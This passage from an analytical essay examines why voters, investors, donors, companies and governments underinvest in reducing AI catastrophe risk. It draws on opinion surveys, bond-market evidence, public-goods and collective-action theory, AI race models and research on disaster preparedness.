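Some ways of making AI feel closer do seem to change which policies people support. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation, so the workers didn't have to trust a forecast. The videos affected support for restrictive policies such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

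Opinion about data centres has also moved fast. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 per cent in February and March to 61 per cent in June and July. Most respondents took part both times, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise. Over the same period, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Nearby construction seems to change opinion more than a predicted date for advanced AI does.

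### How much people's own interests shape their views

The argument from short timelines also assumes that people's policy views depend on what they personally stand to lose. Political scientists have doubted this for decades. *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting* (Sears, Lau and colleagues, 1980) found that Americans' own circumstances, such as unemployment or lack of health insurance, predicted their views on the relevant policies much less well than party and ideology did. Self-interest matters more when the stake is large and obvious. Smokers, for example, oppose cigarette taxes far more than non-smokers do. Extinction would be an enormous loss, but the chance that AI will cause it is not obvious to most people.

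The Annenberg survey allows a rough check for AI. In early 2026, American respondents said whether they were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, and whether the government had done enough to regulate AI.

| Group | Worried about own job or hours | Government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 29% | 70% |
| Aged 30–49 | 44% | 57% |
| Aged 50–64 | 28% | 65% |
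| Aged 65 and over | 8% | 73% |
| Democrats | 35% | 77% |
| Republicans | 21% | 53% |

People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about their own work and the least likely to want more regulation. People over 65, most of whom no longer work, wanted it most. By the summer the two groups were closer, at 64 and 70 per cent, so the pattern may not last. But there is no sign of the strong opposite pattern that self-interest would predict. Party made a bigger difference than age. Some of the party gap may come from self-interest, since Democrats were also more worried about their own jobs.

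People seem to worry about AI more for the country than for themselves. In the summer survey, 58 per cent of Americans expected AI to hurt employment, while in the spring only 29 per cent were worried about their own job or hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because 30 per cent of the spring respondents weren't working, and about 41 per cent of those who were working were worried. Battiston and colleagues also concluded that their respondents were concerned about job losses in society rather than their own, although they note that other recent research has found the opposite.

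This is less of a problem for catastrophe than for unemployment. AI could take other people's jobs without affecting a particular voter's, but human extinction would include every voter. Someone who considers only the country's good still has an excellent reason to want protection from extinction.

The weak influence of self-interest is a bigger problem for the view that people neglect catastrophe risk because it falls on later generations. If voters often support policies that do nothing for them personally, they might also have supported measures that mainly protect their grandchildren. In that case, moving the danger into their own lifetimes would remove a smaller obstacle than that view assumes.

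### Which warnings people find persuasive

People who want stricter rules for AI have begun to test which warnings persuade the public. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can rate every message as compelling.

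Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. People aged 18 to 24 liked it more than most groups did, but even among them it came fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, and a message that everyone will die may make them defensive. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of very fast AI progress feels unrealistic. And they engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. Any of these could be true, but the ranking can't show which, or whether people just thought extinction was unlikely.

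The test also measured only which messages people preferred to others, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. It wasn't designed to compare near dates with distant ones. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they were looking for a message to use. Their focus groups suggest that the winning theme may not produce much action. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

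Nuclear war seems to be a counterexample to the view that people can't engage with the end of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, affected public opinion and policy. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, people find it hard to fear extinction from AI because they can't picture it, and an earlier date doesn't make it easier to picture.

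### From opinion to a signature

General support for controls on AI is already high. In the AIMS survey, 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause in AI development and 63 per cent supported a ban on general AI smarter than humans. Some of this support is shallow. Seventy-one per cent supported government regulation that slows AI down, but when the Sentience Institute worded the question in terms of opposition, 37 per cent opposed it. These two figures add up to 108 per cent, so some people must have agreed with whatever the question proposed.

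In October and November 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and AI. Few knew much about either. When asked to choose among three answers for how systems like ChatGPT work, only 24 per cent correctly picked prediction, whereas random guessing would have produced about a third. Two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

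The researchers then showed some respondents a fictitious politician's statement. An optimistic version promised new jobs and higher productivity, a pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse conditions, and a balanced one combined the two. All respondents could then say whether they would sign one of three matching petitions, and the survey ended with a link to their chosen petition on Change.org.

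Among people who had read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent said they would sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43 per cent said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said yes.

The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, a larger effect than any Menon and Zhang reported for a date. But it didn't significantly increase willingness to sign, and the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by about 3 points. When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the same people around the turn of the year, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on which policies people wanted.

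A 3 per cent signing rate is hard to judge. Signing meant leaving the survey and opening another website, and Battiston and colleagues point out that 3 per cent of the American population would still amount to 6.8 million signatures. They didn't offer petitions on other subjects for comparison. If only 3 per cent would also have signed one about health care, the gap between words and action reflects how people respond to petitions in general, not how they feel about AI. The petitions also concerned jobs and the economy, so people who fear extinction may not have seen much point in them.

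Politicians have some reason to avoid the subject even if voters want action. Parties look for issues that divide voters, but people who had read any of the statements were less drawn to the one-sided petitions. The researchers also cite earlier work in which promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. Picking a side is also risky for a party because nobody yet knows who will gain or lose from AI. Politicians may therefore never call on voters who might have acted on their worries.

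### What interest rates show about investors' beliefs

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong about the future. Interest rates therefore give some idea of whether people with savings expect AI to transform the world soon.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of either a boom or a catastrophe should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today. Fewer people then want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because a boom might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

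The simplest version of the argument uses a standard formula called the Ramsey rule, with a term added for the risk of death:

*r = ρ + m + γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is their yearly risk of death, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Chow and colleagues define AI that goes well as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year. If *γ* is 1, a rise in growth from 2 to 30 per cent that was certain to happen would add 28 percentage points to the interest rate. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk would add one percentage point.

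Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also checked whether growth and interest rates move together. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Data from 89 countries gave similar results. In a blog post about the same argument, they wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less.

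Real rates have risen since. Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year American real rate was 2.75 per cent at the end of March, the highest for 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thought it would be far higher if investors shared the beliefs of people in San Francisco. By 2 December the ten-year real rate was 2.91 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Chinn showed in *Is It Real?* (2026) that most of the rise in ten-year rates between February and September came from real rates rather than higher expected inflation.

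The rise may have causes other than investors coming to believe in short timelines. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links it to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, which can raise interest rates even if lenders expect ordinary growth. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits alone. If AI had been keeping long-term rates high, he would have expected them to fall when AI shares dropped sharply in early November, but they hardly moved. A single week is weak evidence, but it counts against AI as the main cause.

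Interest rates are also a poor guide to moderate fears of extinction. A bond is worthless to an investor who dies before it pays out, so someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction before then should pay about 10 per cent less for it. Spreading that discount over the bond's life gives the extra annual interest it would have to pay.

| Chance of extinction before the bond pays out | Added to the 10-year rate | Added to the 30-year rate |
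|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A ten-year real rate of 2.91 per cent is hard to reconcile with investors who see an even chance of extinction by 2036. Even if the rate would otherwise be zero, the chance could be at most about 25 per cent. But the 1 per cent risk in Jones's baseline would add just a tenth of a point to the rate, too little to distinguish from everything else that moves interest rates. Investors could therefore believe in a risk large enough to justify a big safety budget with almost no visible effect on bond prices.

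The response of bond prices to AI news is more puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) looked at US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Rates should have risen if the releases had convinced investors that a boom or a catastrophe was nearer. The falls came mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier.

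Taken at face value, the results mean that investors responded to good news about AI by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. When an early version of the paper appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No". In their latest version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI.

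Taken at face value, the effect seems too large. In the simplest model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless plenty, by about 0.1 percentage points. If those effects lasted and added up, 30 releases would have lowered the estimate by about 3 points. Investors' estimate in 2022 would then have been at least 3 per cent a year, which is hard to believe given how low real rates were.

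Andrews and Farboodi discuss other reasons why good news about AI would lower interest rates even if investors expected a boom. Profits from AI may go mostly to shareholders, in which case the households whose saving determines bond prices would expect to be poorer even as the economy grows. Rich households may put much of their gains into safe bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. In any of these cases, low rates would no longer show that investors don't expect a boom.

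Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to treating all economic growth alike. If AI only made more of what people already buy, they would have less reason to save. But if it led to something new, such as a drug that added 20 healthy years of life, many people would save hard to afford it.

Some investors are betting on AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and cite forecasts of about twice that for 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. But they could earn those profits in an economy growing at 5 per cent a year, a rate Halperin thinks would be hard to detect in interest rates. Their shareholders can believe that very capable AI is a few years away and still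 see no danger to themselves that is worth paying to avoid.

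## Why people who share a danger still leave its prevention to others

People who think AI may kill them within ten years have a reason to want safer AI, but not necessarily to pay for it. Their own money is too little to make a difference, and they get whatever safety others pay for anyway. Economists call leaving the cost to others free-riding, and a shorter timeline does almost nothing to discourage it. On Jones's assumptions, counting the cost of every year in which people pay, a dollar spent on safety returns about 13 cents to living Americans if the danger is 40 years away and 42 cents if it is 10 years away. A single American gets about one part in 340 million of either amount, so even the larger return gives a selfish person no practical reason to contribute.

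The selfish person in Jones's model pays only because the model has everyone spend the same amount at the same time. His results show how large a compulsory tax a selfish person would vote for, but they don't measure how much that person would give voluntarily.

### Samuelson's condition

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, a good is public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others, a condition the economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1954, and if no one can be excluded from it, which Richard Musgrave added later. Protection from extinction meets both conditions about as fully as anything could, because one person's safety takes nothing from anyone else's and the protection covers everyone.

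A baker should bake another loaf if one customer will pay what it costs. Many people can use the same unit of a public good at once, so a community should add up what all of them would pay. It should keep buying more until

*MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MC*

Here *MRS₁*, the first person's marginal rate of substitution, is how much other consumption that person would give up for one more unit, and *MC* is the cost of that unit. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis when taxes don't distort people's decisions.

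In his *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* (1955), Samuelson recalled having shown the "fatal inability" of any decentralised market or voting mechanism to meet the condition. If people's taxes depend on how much they say they value safety, they will say they value it less than they do. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson considered teaching citizens to answer honestly, but he didn't expect it to work and proposed no other solution.

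In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to build. If they share the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays for all of it, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does. So neither pays, and both miss the 25 they would have gained by sharing the cost.

Real people are more generous than this. In a typical experiment, ten players each receive €10 and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with €20, but a player who gives nothing while the others give everything ends up with €28. Contributions usually total 40 to 60 per cent of the maximum, though they fall when the game is repeated. However, a player gets back 20 cents of every euro contributed, while someone who donates to AI safety gets back far less.

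### One dollar at three levels

Shulman and Thornley's package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters costs $400 billion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Their figures can be used to calculate the return on one dollar for the person who pays it, for that person's country and for the world.

1. The package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. At $7 million a life, this is worth $3,850 to each of them.
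2. Dividing $3,850 by 400 billion gives one citizen's return on a dollar of their own money, about a hundred-millionth of a dollar. A donor would have to give $1 million to buy one cent's worth of safety for themselves.
3. The same dollar protects all 330 million Americans, who together get about $3.18.
4. It also protects everyone else. If all 8.3 billion people alive valued their safety as much as Americans do, the world would get about $80.

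These returns leave out discounting and assume that each dollar achieves as much as the average dollar in the package. The $80 is also too high, because Samuelson's condition adds up the dollars people would give up, and people in poorer countries can pay less for the same protection, which doesn't mean their lives matter less. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, and Americans have about a quarter of the world's income, the world's return is closer to $13.

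If funded by a tax, the package would cost each American about $1,200 over ten years and provide them with safety worth $3,850, or about $1,960 after discounting at 7 per cent. A selfish American should therefore vote for the tax but donate nothing.

### Why agreement is not enough

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that the members of a large group will not voluntarily act in their common interest even if they all agree on what it is and how to achieve it. He compared them to firms in a competitive industry. All the firms would like a higher price, but none cuts its own output, because it would sell less and hardly move the price. For the same reason, none will pay for a lobby to ask for a tariff. Olson pointed out that even with patriotism, no major state in modern history has been able to support itself through voluntary contributions.

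If Olson is right, nearly everyone could want safer AI and still do nothing about it. Large groups that do organise usually offer what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. His dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the examples of medical associations that provide members with journals and insurance, and unions that make membership a condition of employment. It is hard to think of an equivalent for the people AI might kill, an even larger group than the consumers and taxpayers he lists as mostly unorganised. The leading AI companies are few, and each would get a large share of the benefit from a favourable law, so they have a much stronger reason to lobby.

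Taken literally, the theory predicts less cooperation than actually occurs. For instance, listeners give money to public radio although they could listen for free. People contribute partly because they think free-riding is unfair or because they enjoy giving.

### Why voters stay uninformed

Voting for the tax runs into a similar difficulty, because good government is also a public good. Anthony Downs explained why in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), in a passage reproduced by the economics blogger DBx (2017). One person's vote is "lost in a sea of other votes", so well-informed voters get the same government as their ill-informed neighbours. Neither group has a selfish reason to spend an evening reading about AI policy. Economists call this rational ignorance. Downs concluded that because everyone is in the same position, elections don't reflect what voters would want if they had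 found out more.

Suppose one vote has a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding an election, and the winner would introduce the $400 billion package. The voter would gain about $2,600 after tax, before discounting, so a 1-in-60-million chance of that gain is worth less than a hundredth of a cent. But all Americans together would gain about $870 billion, and the same chance of that is worth $14,500. Voters who cared about each of their fellow citizens just 1 per cent as much as about themselves would value that chance at $145, which would give them a reason to learn about the issue and vote.

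Since many people seem to vote with the country's interests in mind, Downs's argument probably explains less of the public's ignorance than it first appears to. It also applies to every national issue. One voter can't decide a war or the price of health care either, yet far more voters call those issues important. Congress spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on defence, which is also a public good. So free-riding between citizens can explain why political pressure for AI safety is weak, but not why it is weaker than the pressure for other public goods. Defence may get more support partly because contractors and towns with military bases profit directly from the spending and lobby for it.

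### What a government should do alone

A government can tax, so once it decides to act, its citizens can no longer free-ride on each other. It might still prefer to leave the work to other countries. But the United States would benefit from funding Shulman and Thornley's package even if no other country spent anything, because each dollar returns $1.29 after discounting, counting only benefits to Americans already alive in 2025.

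Olson worked out that one member of a group will provide a public good alone when its share of the benefit is larger than the cost as a share of the total benefit. If foreigners' willingness to pay is proportional to their income, Americans would get about 25 per cent of the benefit of the package. The package costs about 8 per cent of the total benefit before discounting and 16 per cent after, so the United States meets Olson's condition either way. It would still buy less safety than the world needs, because it would stop once another dollar returned less than a dollar to Americans. Smaller countries would then have little reason to add anything, which Olson described as the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

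Free-riding between countries would therefore lead the American government to spend less than would be best for the world and to complain that its allies spend even less. But it doesn't explain why the government gives its main AI testing office at most $10 million a year, when the interests of living Americans would probably justify spending tens of billions on AI safety.

If raising a dollar in tax costs the economy another 30 cents, the $1.29 return to living Americans no longer covers the cost. Bergstrom's proviso concerns this kind of distortion. With the 0.5-point cut in risk that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, each dollar of cost, including that loss, would still return about $5.

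How well money reduces the risk matters more. In Jones's baseline, the first dollar spent on reducing it returns only 42 cents to Americans, which implies about $1.70 for the world. No country would then pay alone, though together they should. If that baseline is right, free-riding between countries can explain much of the shortfall. But the baseline is probably too pessimistic about small budgets.

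### When only a coalition should pay

Shulman and Thornley also consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not fund it alone, but a coalition of countries that split the cost should.

A small coalition might be enough. If the European Union's 450 million people value a life half as highly as Americans do, the measure is worth about $440 billion to them after discounting, which brings the combined US and EU benefit to nearly $1.09 trillion. If the two divided the cost in proportion to their benefits, the United States would pay about $595 billion and the EU about $405 billion, and each would gain slightly more than it paid.

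Neither could free-ride on the other in this case, because the measure would fail if either withdrew, but they could still argue over their shares. Olson warned that when a public good depends on every member's pledge, any member can hold out for a bribe. If a treaty needed 190 governments to sign, each of them could do this.

The problem is worse if the measure is a slowdown instead of a research programme, which costs a country only money. A country that slows down its own companies may lose its lead to a rival whose AI is no safer.

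### Companies in a race

The owners and staff of AI companies would die in an extinction along with everyone else. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees could lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points by delaying a new model for a month. At $7 million a life, the delay is worth $3.5 million to the employees and more than $900 billion to the world, even with foreign lives valued in proportion to income. If the delay cost $100 million in lost sales, the company would have a financial reason to release the model without delay, even if it valued its employees' lives ten times as highly.

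The chief executive of an AI company has much more influence over the risk than a voter in Downs's theory has over an election. But most of the harm would fall on other people, and a competitor might release a dangerous model anyway.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* (for enmity) is how much a team minds losing.

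If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*, the second team can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below *s − Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning would then be worth about *s − Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s(1 − e)*. The second team will therefore overtake whenever *s* is greater than *Δ/e*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below *Δ/e* to stay ahead. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and the *n* teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each chooses a safety level of *1/(ne)*, up to a maximum of 1.

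| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages depend on an artificial scale for capability, so they aren't forecasts. In the model, every team loses everything in a disaster, whoever causes it, yet fear for their own lives isn't enough to stop teams from taking large risks. The risk falls when teams care less about who wins or have fewer competitors, and it rises when they know more about their rivals.

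*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models companies that choose between careful and careless development over many rounds. Careless companies work *v* times as fast but may have an accident that wipes out their own winnings. If being first is worth far more than anything a company earns along the way, two careful companies do better than two careless ones once the risk of an accident exceeds *1 − 1/v*. Carelessness still tends to spread unless the risk exceeds *1 − 1/(3v)*, because a careless company that avoids an accident takes the whole prize from a careful one. If skipping precautions makes the work 50 per cent faster, companies tend to cut corners when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, even though all of them would be better off if none did.

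The result depends on the prize being close. If it is decades away, earnings before then matter more, and in some cases the best level of risk in the model is even higher than companies would choose. Short timelines may therefore weaken companies' incentives for safety while they also put more living people in danger.

Companies also disagree about how dangerous their systems are. Shulman and Thornley point out that, all else equal, the companies that most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. Suppose five companies put the risk from a new model at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 per cent, and each would release it if it thought the risk was below 5 per cent. Their average estimate is 10 per cent, but the company that estimates 2 per cent would still release the model.

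### Whether small groups and rich donors can pay instead

Olson's argument is much weaker for small groups, whose members each get a noticeable share of the benefit. It makes sense for the households next to a planned data centre to organise against it, since they would all have to live with its noise, but they have almost no selfish reason to organise against extinction.

Self-interest can't justify one person paying for everyone's safety, however rich that person is. A selfish billionaire would gain from buying the $400 billion package only if they valued their own life at more than $700 trillion, about six times what the world produces in a year.

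Large donors must therefore be giving mainly for other people's sake. For someone who cares equally about everyone alive today, the package costs about $88,000 per expected life saved. Charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for several thousand dollars, so such a donor should usually support them first. Funding AI safety alone could compete with these charities if it were more effective than the package as a whole. For example, if the $10 billion for AI lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, it would save lives for about $4,300 each. Donors who also value future generations have much more reason to give, which may be why so many of the largest donors care about the distant future.

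These donors have shown that a few people can supply a public good, since one couple provides more than half of this year's grants. But even their $1 billion is a small fraction of what the interests of living Americans would justify spending, and donors can't require a company to test its models.

According to the encyclopedia, listeners in one public radio fundraising campaign pledged more after hearing about another donor's large gift. Olson's theory suggests instead that one large donor would leave everyone else with less reason to give. Government money does displace some private giving to public radio, but only 12 to 19 cents for each dollar. If donors to AI safety behave similarly, the largest gifts have probably not discouraged many others.

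## How voters and governments treat disasters that strike within a lifetime

If people neglect catastrophic risks mainly because most of the victims aren't born yet, we would expect them to prepare well for floods, earthquakes and pandemics. The victims of these disasters are alive beforehand, and many of them can vote. If governments neglect these dangers too, we can explain neglect without appealing to future generations' absence from politics, though that absence could still make it worse.

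### Votes for relief

American elections offer a good test because the federal government records its spending in each county before and after disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined these records with estimates of disaster damage and presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties. Relief spending covered payments made after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood-control works, firefighter training, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

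They then related the vote share of the president's party in each county to spending there over the previous three years. They controlled for damage, the party's previous vote share, lasting differences between counties and national swings. The results therefore depend on whether the party did better in a county when spending rose more there than in other counties.

When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per resident, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Extra preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and even at the favourable end of the margin of error, the same increase would have gained the party only about 0.1 points.

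A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles lowered damage in the next cycle by about 0.1 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, while the government had spent only $670 million on preparedness over the two cycles before. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7 of damage in the next cycle. Flood defences last for years, so Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar prevents about $15 of damage in total, after allowing for interest and wear.

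The $15 estimate has a statistical margin of error from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. An additional dollar would probably bring a smaller return than the average one, because officials tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

Federal spending followed voting patterns. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent $5.00 per American on relief and $1.41 on preparedness for natural disasters. Before the 2004 election, it spent $68.18 on relief and $0.53 on preparedness. Counties also received about 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point the president's party had won there at the last election.

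Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over all three years, which suggests that voters were not simply forgetting what a president did early in the term. Voters also gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within a single term, which suggests that the problem was not confusion about which president to thank. They did reward relief that went directly to people and businesses, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Since nearly all preparedness spending goes to public goods, this difference could explain much of the result. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to test whether voters would reward a payment for strengthening their own house.

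Voters may have a sensible reason to reward disaster relief. They can see how a president handles a flood but not the floods that a levee prevented, so good relief may be the best available sign of competence. However, clearing debris well also shows competence, and it won no votes. Under either explanation, a president who wants votes has the same reason to wait for a flood and then spend on relief. The incentive to spend on AI safety is probably as weak as the incentive to prevent floods, because hardly any of the money would be paid directly to voters.

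### What people choose when someone asks them

Voters seem to favor disaster preparedness more than their votes suggest. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave $48 million to preparedness. By their figures, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, which would put preparedness at about $3 million of every $100 million.

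People with no firm view may have split the money roughly in half, so the $48 million could overstate their enthusiasm. Still, the result makes voter opposition a less likely reason for governments to neglect preparedness. More probably, voters would accept much more preparedness but don't think about it when they choose a president.

Bechtel and Mannino found no sign that people who had lived through a disaster or expected one gave more to preparedness, as they should have if they were responding to their own danger. The third of respondents with the most experience of disasters gave $0.6 million more than the third with the least, and those who thought a disaster in their county most likely gave $0.3 million more than those who thought it least likely. Both differences are well within the margin of error of about $2 million. County records of damage and injuries didn't predict people's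 answers either.

People who expected a disaster did seem somewhat more supportive of a local flood dam, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for political views. These results are a problem for the argument from short timelines, and they fit Jain's poll, in which voters who thought AI would probably cause extinction were hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority.

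Information about whether prevention works had a clearer effect. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more to preparedness than those who hadn't read this. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. AI safety campaigners have no comparable estimate of how much damage prevention would avert. Reducing the price of the flood dam from $14 million to $2 million raised support by only about 5 points on a 100-point scale.

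Voters have sometimes approved spending on disaster prevention. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In Los Angeles County, 67 per cent voted for it, although most of the money would not directly protect the county. Katrina had apparently persuaded them to pay for flood control elsewhere in the state.

Healy and Malhotra also found some evidence that voters had rewarded Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s. It gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 per cent more favourable to them in participating counties than in others. The government didn't choose the communities at random, so something else about them could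 explain the difference. If the effect was real, governments may be able to win votes for prevention by making it visible and involving local people.

Concern about a disaster also fades. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2 per cent of voters there called flood protection the top concern. The 2008 question allowed only one choice, so the true fall was smaller, though probably still large.

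### Impatience and doubt

People may refuse to pay now for a later benefit because they care less about the future, or because they doubt the benefit will arrive. If an AI catastrophe could happen soon, the benefit of preventing it is also closer, which should make impatient people more willing to pay. It may do little to persuade people who think the government would waste the money.

In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) tried to separate the two. They showed 1,067 Americans a plan for Social Security, the public pension system, that would raise taxes and trim benefits slightly to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some people read that the system would run into trouble in 5 years, others in 10 or 40. Support was about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when the trouble was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away.

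About half of this difference came between 5 and 10 years. The rest came between 10 and 40 years and was small enough to be due to chance. If people think about AI in the same way, moving its forecast date from the 2060s to the 2030s may raise support for safety spending only a little.

The respondents may also have narrowed the gap themselves. Half of those who read that trouble was 40 years away later said they expected it within 20 years, while those who read that it was 5 or 10 years away mostly gave answers close to that.

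Doubt seems to explain most of the difference. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot of their taxes and had read no reassurance about the plan, willingness to pay was 18 points lower on a 100-point scale when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. Among people who thought the government wasted less, the delay had no detectable effect. After a second round of the survey, the published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), also concluded that impatience explained little of the difference.

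In a later summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) reported that telling people the reform would be easy to carry out significantly reduced the effect of the benefit's date on their support. They also found little evidence that people opposed the distant benefit because they expected to be dead by then. If that is also true of AI, bringing the danger within people's lifetimes removes a reason for opposition that few of them had.

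Other evidence suggests impatience matters more. Bechtel and Mannino found that the most patient third of their respondents gave about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient third, and were 6 to 7 points more supportive of the dam. Trust in politicians made no difference in their survey. But patient people may differ from impatient ones in other ways, a problem Jacobs and Matthews avoided by assigning the dates at random. In *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, Christensen and Rapeli had people choose between hypothetical policies, some of which would bring results only after several elections. People only slightly preferred quicker results. Voters are probably impatient, but not enough to explain severe neglect of a danger ten years away.

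Doubt about public works can be reasonable. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's flood defences and planned to finish in 1978. It moved the completion date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck.

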